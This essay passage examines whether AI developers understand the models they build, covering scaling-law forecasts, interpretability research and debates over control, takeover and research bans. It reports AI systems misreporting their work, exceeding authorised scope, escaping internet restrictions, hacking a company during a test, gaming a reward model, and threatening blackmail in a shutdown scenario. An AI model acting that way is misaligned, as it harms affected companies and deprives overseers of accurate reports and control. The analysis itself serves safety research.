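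The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote that they didn't want less invention. By rigour they mainly meant better experiments, with simple, controlled tests of why a method works, and they regarded "because it worked" as a last resort. They also said Rahimi had accidentally left out a sentence praising batch normalisation. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed ablation, which means removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. The noise experiment by Santurkar and colleagues is the same sort of controlled test.

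LeCun's history is good evidence that progress doesn't have to wait for theory, but it doesn't show that an explanation always arrives or how long it takes. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a researcher's blog post on the dispute, compares machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a mathematical basis, by which time people had been making codes for many centuries.

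### Where the theory stands

Simon and colleagues, who are theorists themselves, call current understanding "primitive". They say that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory has little influence on daily practice. But their main argument is that a theory is emerging that will resemble mechanics in physics, with precise predictions about averages and overall trends instead of individual parameters. They list ten open problems that they expect it to solve within the next decade, though they accept that a theory of large language models will take considerable time.

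One of their best examples concerns the curvature of the loss surface. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, so each step crosses the minimum but lands closer to it. At a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and each step lands further away. The boundary between the two cases is a curvature of 2/η, which is 200 at this learning rate.

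In experiments, the curvature rises to about 2/η, the boundary beyond which one would expect training to fail, and then stays there. Theorists can now explain this: the growing jumps move the network towards flatter parts of the surface, which lowers the curvature again. Equations based on this explanation closely match the path of real networks during training.

Theorists still cannot explain why the curvature rises, except in very simplified networks. The equations also describe training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Developers train language models on small batches, usually with optimisers such as AdamW, and theorists have not yet fully extended the explanation to those conditions.

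## Does knowing how to produce a capable model tell you what it will do?

A complete theory of training would explain why a method lowers the loss, but it wouldn't describe the resulting model. A developer can know the network design, the training data, the objective and the value of every parameter, and still have no idea which computation produces a given answer or how the model will act in a new situation.

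### What the recipe leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this gap with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the online supplement to their book, they write that its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. People had put each number there for a reason. In a language model, training sets the numbers, and nobody decides what any of them is for. Another page of the supplement, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, adds that the machinery behind one behaviour might be spread across a thousand places in the network, so there may not be a short, complete description of how the model works.

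Deep Blue's builders couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how it chose them. It searched through legal moves and picked the one that scored best under rules they had written, so they could rule out its doing anything else. A language model's training recipe doesn't reveal how the model chooses its output. "Predict the next token" describes how the training program scored the network, but doesn't specify what the network computes to score well.

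Some people have denied that the gap exists. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun signed a statement telling the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models being black boxes. The firm later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later conceded that the claim wasn't true.

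In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott grants that researchers know what a language model learns to predict and how training adjusts its parameters. For the most open models, they also know the training text, the final parameters and every arithmetic operation. But they don't know which abilities will develop as a by-product of learning to predict text, or how the parameters produce those abilities. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers adjust until it gives off the right exhaust fumes for each input. The engineers then discover that it has also learned to drive, and although they can see every cog, they don't know which ones steer.

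People often sum this up by saying that language models are grown, not made. Trott has used the phrase and likes part of it, because a gardener chooses the soil, water and light but doesn't control how the plant develops. But he thinks the metaphor doesn't explain what people fail to understand, or why, and that a plain sentence can. The metaphor could also wrongly suggest that everything about the result is equally unpredictable.

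### Forecasting the loss

Developers can forecast the loss very accurately. Marin, which trains language models in the open, recorded a forecast before the largest run in its Delphi series, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, 300 times the compute lowers the loss by about 25%, so the error was tiny compared with the change Marin had to predict.

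Loss during training is predictable too, not just the final loss. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall on a single curve after a simple rescaling. A developer could compare an expensive run with that curve to notice early if it has gone wrong.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further these forecasts reach beyond the test runs. An error of 0.005 in the fitted exponent puts the forecast of the reducible loss off by about 3% after a 300-fold increase in compute and about 7% after a million-fold increase. Changing the training data or the optimiser can also change the curve.

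A good forecast takes skill as well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mainly on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size:

| Combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
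| 64 | Clearly visible, but weak forecasts |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models are unusually sensitive to their settings, so a team that tunes them carelessly may conclude that there is no law to find.

### Forecasting test scores

Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. A linear scaling law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. Performance jumps suddenly on some tasks, while on others it gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers.

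Other studies have made more accurate forecasts over smaller increases in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports accuracy forecasts that were off by less than 3 percentage points on average, for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to make the forecasts. But the fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The method therefore works for tasks that smaller models can already do a little, and it doesn't forecast when an ability will first appear.

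*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar limit for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were useful if the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The typical error was then about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves half the problems, an error of that size gives a forecast of 47% or 54%. When the forecasts relied only on smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted formula became unreliable.

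These failures are a little surprising because loss and ability are closely connected. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same pretraining data, even if their designs differ. But we can't infer from this which capabilities a model will have at a loss that no model has yet reached. OpenAI forecast GPT-3's loss well but still had to train the model to find out that it could add three-digit numbers. The connection also concerns pretraining, so it helps little in predicting what human feedback or reinforcement learning will change.

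### Forecasting behaviour

A developer may also want to know whether a model will lie about its work or go beyond what a user has authorised. No established formula uses compute and data to predict how often a model will do such things.

A developer who assumes that a new model will behave like earlier ones can underestimate its risks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI stressed that the attacks were simulated and touched no real systems.

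Good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately taught to cheat on programming tasks. The model then began to misbehave in broader ways that it hadn't been trained to. After safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chat but still misbehaved when it worked on programming tasks by itself, so testing it only in conversation would have made the safety training look successful.

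Predictions of a model's behaviour are poor mainly because nobody has a general method for making them. There is no record of failed behaviour forecasts to compare with the 39% for test scores.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained model computes from the numbers inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a success from 2024. Many models answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined this mistake in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the most active parts of the network usually respond to dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but notes that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

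By 2026 researchers could do more. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to read the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning when it doesn't write them out. A transformer holds a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Only the last version translates directly into words, through the matrix W that gives each possible next token a score. To translate earlier versions, the researchers worked out how a small change to a vector in a middle layer would change the final vectors at that position and later ones. They averaged the answer over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. The translation of a middle-layer vector h is then:

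scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm is the network's usual normalisation step. The highest-scoring words are those that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method is called the Jacobian lens because such a matrix is known as a Jacobian.

The researchers tried the lens on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the network, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Its appearance could have been a side effect of the real computation, so the researchers replaced the part of the vector that stood for "spider" with an equally strong "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed to 6.

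| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name an author who wrote in the passage's language | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The swaps don't always work. On 50 questions with one hidden step, the intended new answer ranked first 70% of the time in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a wider test that applied sixteen kinds of question to countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The lens picks out something the model uses, but it doesn't come close to fully explaining how the model answers even simple questions.

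The last row of the table shows another limit. The model uses the fact that the passage is in Spanish to continue it, but that information doesn't pass through the activity that the lens can read. This activity accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the vectors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the strongest contents of this activity, the model still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. A misbehaviour that training had made habitual might likewise bypass the lens. The lens also identifies only concepts that fit in one token, doesn't show how they relate, and produces mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model for dangerous plans.

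If a model's silent reasoning runs through things it might say later, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. This prediction about behaviour was correct, which is rarer than an explanation after the fact. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection when interrupted mid-task and asked for one, then tested it without asking for any reflections. In 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the ethical concepts that the training had added raised the score to 0.22. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it has released the code, so others can try the method on open ones.

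Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what the big problems in AI require. They also say it has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had of their machine, though they admit they didn't calculate this figure. Both guesses predate the Jacobian lens, which gives readable words for part of a model's activity. The lens doesn't give a meaning for each parameter, so it still falls far short of what Deep Blue's engineers understood.

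### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers still learn the most important facts about a new model by testing it, as OpenAI's experience in September 2026 shows. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But internal tests found that it had got worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model.

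Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and keeping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up, which OpenAI calls laziness. A more persistent model may also be more likely to exceed its authorised scope, so the result makes sense in hindsight. But knowing about the trade-off didn't tell OpenAI how this model would balance the two. The company had chosen the design, the data and the rewards, and it still needed the tests to find out. Jain gave the Journal no scores, so outsiders can't judge how large either decline was.

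### Testing as a form of knowledge

One can reply that OpenAI did learn what the model does before the public could use it, without needing to know which parameters were responsible. Medicine often works this way. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Trott also lists anaesthesia among the things people understand less well than a toaster oven. Regulators approve a drug mainly because trials show that it helps and is acceptably safe, and they don't insist on a full explanation of how it works. An anaesthetist with good trial data therefore seems to know something about what the drug will do.

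Test results are knowledge, as the reply says, and we can use statistics to work out how much they provide. If something goes wrong in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no problem in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, so after 3,000 tests without a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

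The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. The comparison with medicine is weaker here because a drug can't react to being in a trial. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. It never resorted to blackmail, but the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in the model's internal activity before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such concepts, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Thousands of clean runs of that test would therefore have been much weaker evidence than the formula implies. The result doesn't show what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real company, because suppressing the concepts puts the network in a state that may never occur in normal use.

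Trial results for a drug also stay useful because the molecule stays the same. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can be worse than the last in the ways that matter for safety, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. Evidence from the old version is therefore only a starting point for assessing the new one.

Tests can also do damage. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Drug trials harm people too, but their volunteers have agreed to the risk, and Hugging Face had not.

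Besides running trials, medical researchers use what they know of chemistry and the body to decide which side effects to look for, and doctors keep reporting problems after a drug goes on sale. Interpretability is beginning to help developers in a similar way. In the blackmail test, the researchers knew which concepts to suppress because they could already read a small part of what the model was computing.

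## Does progress that depends on ideas weaken the claim that capability arrives with little understanding?

Developers still learn what a model will do mainly by testing it. This is the basis for a well-known argument that dangerous AI will probably arrive before anyone understands it well enough to control it. People who make this argument disagree about whether scale is enough to produce such AI.

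### Two versions of the argument

The strong version runs as follows:

1. Developers can build dangerously capable AI by putting more compute and data into methods they already have.
2. Doing so doesn't teach them what the resulting system will do in situations nobody has tested.
3. Nobody can reliably control such a system without knowing that.
4. Developers will build the system once they can.
5. Dangerous AI will therefore arrive before anyone can reliably control it, unless somebody stops its development.

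The weak version has the same last three steps but starts differently:

1. Building dangerously capable AI may take new ideas as well as more compute and data.
2. Researchers can find and use those ideas without learning what the resulting system will do in situations nobody has tested.

This version is weak only in the sense that it claims less, which makes it harder to refute.

| If this is true | Strong version | Weak version |
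|---|---|---|
| Known methods stop improving before AI becomes dangerous | Fails | Survives |
| Researchers can't find better methods without learning what trained models will do | Survives | Fails |
| Nobody has another large idea | Survives | Danger may never come |
| Testing and correction can make a model safe without an explanation | Fails | Fails |

The history since 2017 is only indirect evidence against the strong version of the claim. Someone can accept that every past advance took an idea and still believe that developers need no more of them, because ideas that were once new, such as the transformer, are now known methods. But pretraining alone didn't produce R1-Zero's reasoning, so the next large gain may also need something new.

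### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the weak version. They call the transformer a large breakthrough, and *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* adds that the next one like it "might or might not" send AI past a critical threshold. In *Why a research ban?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AI could be one breakthrough or five away from building smarter AI by itself. They are also unsure whether language models can lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, in the same supplement, says their warning isn't about language models in particular.

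Yudkowsky had doubts about scale before he wrote the book. In a 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3 was evidence against his views. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's views, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. But it didn't persuade him that developers could reach human-level performance by scaling the same design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. He said he had specific ideas about other routes but didn't want to share them, because publishing a correct one would be dangerous.

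Evidence that progress took ideas doesn't contradict *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, which says the field advanced "by finding ways to 'grow' AIs". Finding those ways took ideas, but the paper denies that it deepened anyone's understanding of intelligence.

Soares sometimes writes as if scale explained nearly all AI progress. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) describes modern AI engineering as simply building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data. A commenter objected that this treats parameters, compute and data as commodities whose details don't matter. The objection is fair, because the choice of design and data made a large difference. But Soares's conclusion depends mainly on a different claim, that the fastest route to powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work.

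### Can researchers have good ideas without understanding?

The same commenter compared AI researchers to the Wright brothers. The Wrights began with the published aerodynamics, found that a lot of it was wrong, and made their own measurements by testing gliders. They quickly worked out how to steer once they had a glider good enough to steer. By this account, people who build and measure better models are doing science, and control will come from the same work.

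Another participant replied that modern machine learning is more like ancient cookery and medicine, because its practitioners have rules that work but can't predict or explain how a particular system works.

The Wrights also learned about what they wanted to control by measuring the lift on a wing, which keeps an aircraft up. AI developers' most accurate forecasts are of loss, from which they can learn little about whether a model will lie. Understanding a method may not help much either. DeepSeek could explain every term in the formula that scored R1-Zero's answers, but couldn't tell from the formula that the model would start writing "wait" as it reasoned.

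The objection is correct that some ideas come from studying trained models. If most progress came that way, each gain in capability would bring some knowledge of what models do, and the weak version of the claim would be hard to defend. But the transformer, the GPT models and reasoning trained by reinforcement learning all came from people improving the training method. Researchers have also adopted several smaller improvements, including SwiGLU, that nobody could explain at the time.

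### Would more understanding make AI safer?

Soares argues that if new ideas did bring understanding, that understanding would make AI more capable before it made AI safer. He expects the inside of a language model to be a mess of coincidences and hacks, so researchers would have to untangle the model before they could aim it at a goal they chose. Untangling it would also help it reach correct conclusions faster, because a tangled system wastes effort and makes mistakes.

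Soares guesses that researchers will find it easier to see where a system is inefficient than where its aims are wrong. If so, the first large gains from understanding would be in capability, and other people could use them immediately. Work on control would always lag behind, so he doubts that the world can simply finish it before dangerous systems arrive.

This is a prediction, and interpretability is too young to test it well. Researchers have used interpretability to make small gains in both capability and control, correcting one model's comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 and making another model more honest.

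Quintin Pope, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), is much more optimistic. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%. He argued that new ways to make models capable have usually worked well with existing ways to steer them. For example, if an evolutionary search discovered a new network design, developers could probably still train it with human feedback. He regarded any adjustments needed as ordinary engineering.

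Pope also rejects an analogy that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people now use contraception and eat ice cream. By analogy, a trained AI may end up wanting something very different from what its training rewarded. Pope replies that evolution could only change the genome, which sets up how a person learns. Each person then learns values from scratch, and people today do so in a world their ancestors never saw. Training directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, and the training text is full of examples of human values. On this view, the ice cream example shows what happens when a new learner grows up in a new environment, but is weak evidence of how an already trained model will behave in one.

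That seems a good reason to put less weight on the analogy, but it doesn't show that training will work. Pope himself notes that developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. He also says that alignment researchers rarely get the clear signals of failure that engineers usually depend on. GPT-6.1 Astra also counts somewhat against his view, because it became both more capable and harder to keep within its authorised scope, although OpenAI noticed this before release.

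### What human feedback shows

RLHF is the best example for Pope's side. Christiano and colleagues developed it as a method of control, and it later made language models far more useful. Some ideas therefore improve both control and capability, so a defender of the weak version can claim only that control won't keep up with capability.

Soares thinks people give such methods too much credit. He calls it superficial when a model stops saying bad words, and he thinks a model that answers moral questions convincingly has mostly shown that it can predict what people want to hear. Developers can steer behaviour this way without knowing what causes it, so they can't tell when the same cause will produce different behaviour.

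A commenter on his post described a case from their own work that supports both sides. They were training a language model with rewards from a second model, which read each text and answered yes or no to a question about it. The second model turned out to be more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained the word "yes". The model in training first became a little more agreeable, then started every sentence with "yes", and eventually wrote only that word.

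RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent this. The original model had learned that a text with five yeses in a row probably continues with a sixth, so the penalty hardly applied.

The developer compared several remedies. Stopping the training early gave a model that looked normal, but the faulty reward had already influenced it. Averaging its parameters with those of the original model worked better, though it still meant making a bad model and then repairing it. A more promising idea was to have the two models write separately and to penalise differences in meaning between their outputs, so that the original never saw the run of yeses.

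The developer offered this as evidence that people can find and fix such faults, and in this case they could. But the fault was obvious and harmless. A model that had learned to give misleading answers might have earned high rewards without anyone noticing.

### Engineering before theory

People built safe machines long before they had a full theory of them, as LeCun pointed out in the alchemy dispute. Early steam boilers often exploded, and engineers learned to build better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still argue that AI is different, because a boiler explosion killed only the people near it, and the survivors could study the pieces and try again.

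Soares argues that AI developers will eventually face a test they can't repeat. Once a system is capable enough to take power from people, it will be in a situation it never faced in training. He compares this to making a man the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his position. The townspeople can still throw him out, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. A theory of how the system thinks might allow better tests, but it would be new and unproven. Newton's mechanics gave accurate predictions for centuries, but it would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

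AI developers can also learn from failures, as long as the early ones are small. They had many small failures in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI tightened its controls. Developers might also be able to make the dangerous mistakes in simulation. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* compares this to nuclear weapons. Before the first test, physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they relied on calculation to rule it out. Governments now test weapons in detailed simulations, and the essay's main hope is that developers will do the same with advanced AI, though it concedes that the world doesn't seem to be organising to do this.

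Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have recognised that a test was fictional, and this affected what it did, whereas a bomb doesn't behave better because it is in a simulation. Soares's point about Bob is therefore more than hypothetical, although nobody has shown that the effect is large in most tests.

How much this matters depends on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually. Ngo argued in 2021 that AI would have a fairly smooth effect on the world, because people would fill in for whatever the systems couldn't yet do. Yudkowsky expected sharp thresholds, like the point at which human culture took off. Developers would see many warnings at moderate stakes if Ngo is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, what they learn from small failures might not apply to the system that matters. Several years of increasingly serious incidents fit Ngo's view better so far, but they wouldn't show a threshold that nobody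 has reached.

### What if the ideas don't come?

It is uncertain whether language models will stall, although people who expect a stall often conclude that the danger is far away. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reported little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, and denies that the conclusion follows. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years should last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally large advance in about nine years. His other figures match a simple formula for the chance that the wait is longer than x years:

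P(wait > x) = t / (t + x)

Setting this to 75% gives x = t/3, so there is a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives these results:

| Chance that the advance has come | As large as the transformer | As large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 1 year | within 1.8 years |
| 25% | within 3 years | within 5.3 years |
| 50% | within 9 years | within 16 years |
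| 75% | within 27 years | within 48 years |

The formula uses only the date of the last advance, so it reflects ignorance more than knowledge. The next large idea might also be unrelated to what current systems lack. But Alexander's point still holds, because someone who feels safe needs a reason to expect a long wait, and ignorance doesn't provide one. He adds that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the chips, so they could use a new idea much sooner.

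Steven Byrnes thinks that the need for a new idea makes the situation more dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will find a very different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He takes the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists, because the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome and the same basic design has produced farming, science and rockets.

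Byrnes's estimates of what this would take are tiny by current standards. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level from scratch. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he thinks researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. He expects the new systems in probably 5 to 25 years, though he adds "who knows really".

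If he is right, the delay would be real but would end with almost no warning. Developers would have little time to learn from small failures, and experience with language models might not carry over. Pope's argument that steering methods work with new designs would not help much, because he was describing advances within the current approach.

The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that people will find one soon or that the first working version will need little compute. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, though he gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases. The record since 2017 also counts against his view, because the transformer and the Chinchilla correction helped most at large scale. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom and Doom 1* argued for a slower takeoff. In the later *Interview with Steven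 Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Byrnes still expected a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

### Limits on chips and limits on research

If compute drives progress, governments can slow it by limiting compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on using more than an agreed amount of computation to develop an AI system. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that governments could probably find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train.

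Better methods weaken such a cap from below. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today and the treaty allows 10²⁵. The system becomes legal once better methods have cut the compute it needs by a factor of 100:

| Fall in required compute | Time until the system fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| Half every six years | about 40 years |
| Threefold a year | about 4 years |
| Tenfold a year | 2 years |

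Researchers have defended all three rates, or something close to them, so disagreement about how fast methods improve is also disagreement about how long a cap would work. The faster rates probably exaggerate how soon a cap would stop working. Many improvements help mainly at large scales that a cap would rule out, and developers would also have less compute for finding new ones.

Existing limits on chips seem to restrain AI progress only partly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI gains increasingly come from better algorithms and designs as well as computing power, and that laboratories such as DeepSeek adapt to hardware shortages. But DeepSeek had thousands of advanced chips, so its success doesn't show what a laboratory could do with very few. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a country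 that stops building data centres restricts only one input to superintelligence, and that companies can still move abroad or improve their algorithms.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments would have to restrict research as well, because better algorithms are "just as deadly as better hardware". Article VIII of their draft treaty covers improvements to the methods behind frontier models, training methods suited to consumer hardware, AI approaches beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish the banned research. Article IX would place inspectors inside high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research. Miotti's proposal mainly limits compute, but its treaty text also has to define "algorithmic improvement".

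Yudkowsky and Soares guess, without giving a calculation, that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. The skills are rare, which would help inspectors, and a list of control measures in Jack Clark's newsletter includes tracking important researchers. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. SwiGLU fits on one line, and so does the formula that scores R1-Zero's answers. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models that discussing it is a waste of time. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence if his new approach worked on a gaming card.

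A research ban would also stop work on controlling AI if, as Soares argues, the study that makes AI controllable also makes it more capable. Soares would prefer to stop entirely and look for another route to a good future. As a fallback, he imagines regulators who allow a more capable system only when its developers understand it in detail and can justify the increase in capability. He doubts this would work today, because officials would face many rival claims about safety and have no mature theory to judge them by.

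Even the wording of a treaty depends on which ideas researchers find. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* notes that a treaty could currently set separate rules for training a model and for running it. A system that kept learning while in use, like the ones Sutton wants to build, would make that distinction useless.

### When AI systems find the ideas

Until now, people have thought of each new method, so at least somebody knew what it was. If AI systems take over the search for new methods, a company could adopt an improvement that none of its staff thought of or can explain. The objection that good ideas require understanding would then be even weaker, because the understanding might exist only inside another model.

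The hope that ideas will be slow to arrive would also weaken. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) points out that language models wouldn't have to become superintelligent themselves. If they could do conceptual research 100 times faster than people, they might find the methods that lead to superintelligence. Byrnes disagrees and expects language models to be helpful tools in the search, much as programming libraries and Google were. He adds that he hardly cares who finds the new approach, because the dangerous period comes afterwards.

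AI systems that can do research would have the opposite effect on the policy problem. At present, limits on research would work partly because few people have the necessary skills. AI systems could supply those skills to anyone with enough computers to run them. Inspectors would then learn less from watching human researchers and more from watching chips, and a cap on compute would also limit the search for ideas. Both would be true only while the AI systems doing the research needed a lot of hardware.

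Companies could also choose how much of the search to hand over to AI systems. Another issue of Clark's newsletter describes a proposal for people and AI systems to do AI research together, from the first idea to the experiment. Its supporters think this would find new approaches faster and be easier to follow and steer than AI that improves itself alone. People would then know more about the methods, but they would still need separate work to find out what the resulting models will do. Soares expects AI systems to become useful for raising capability long before they can help much with that work.
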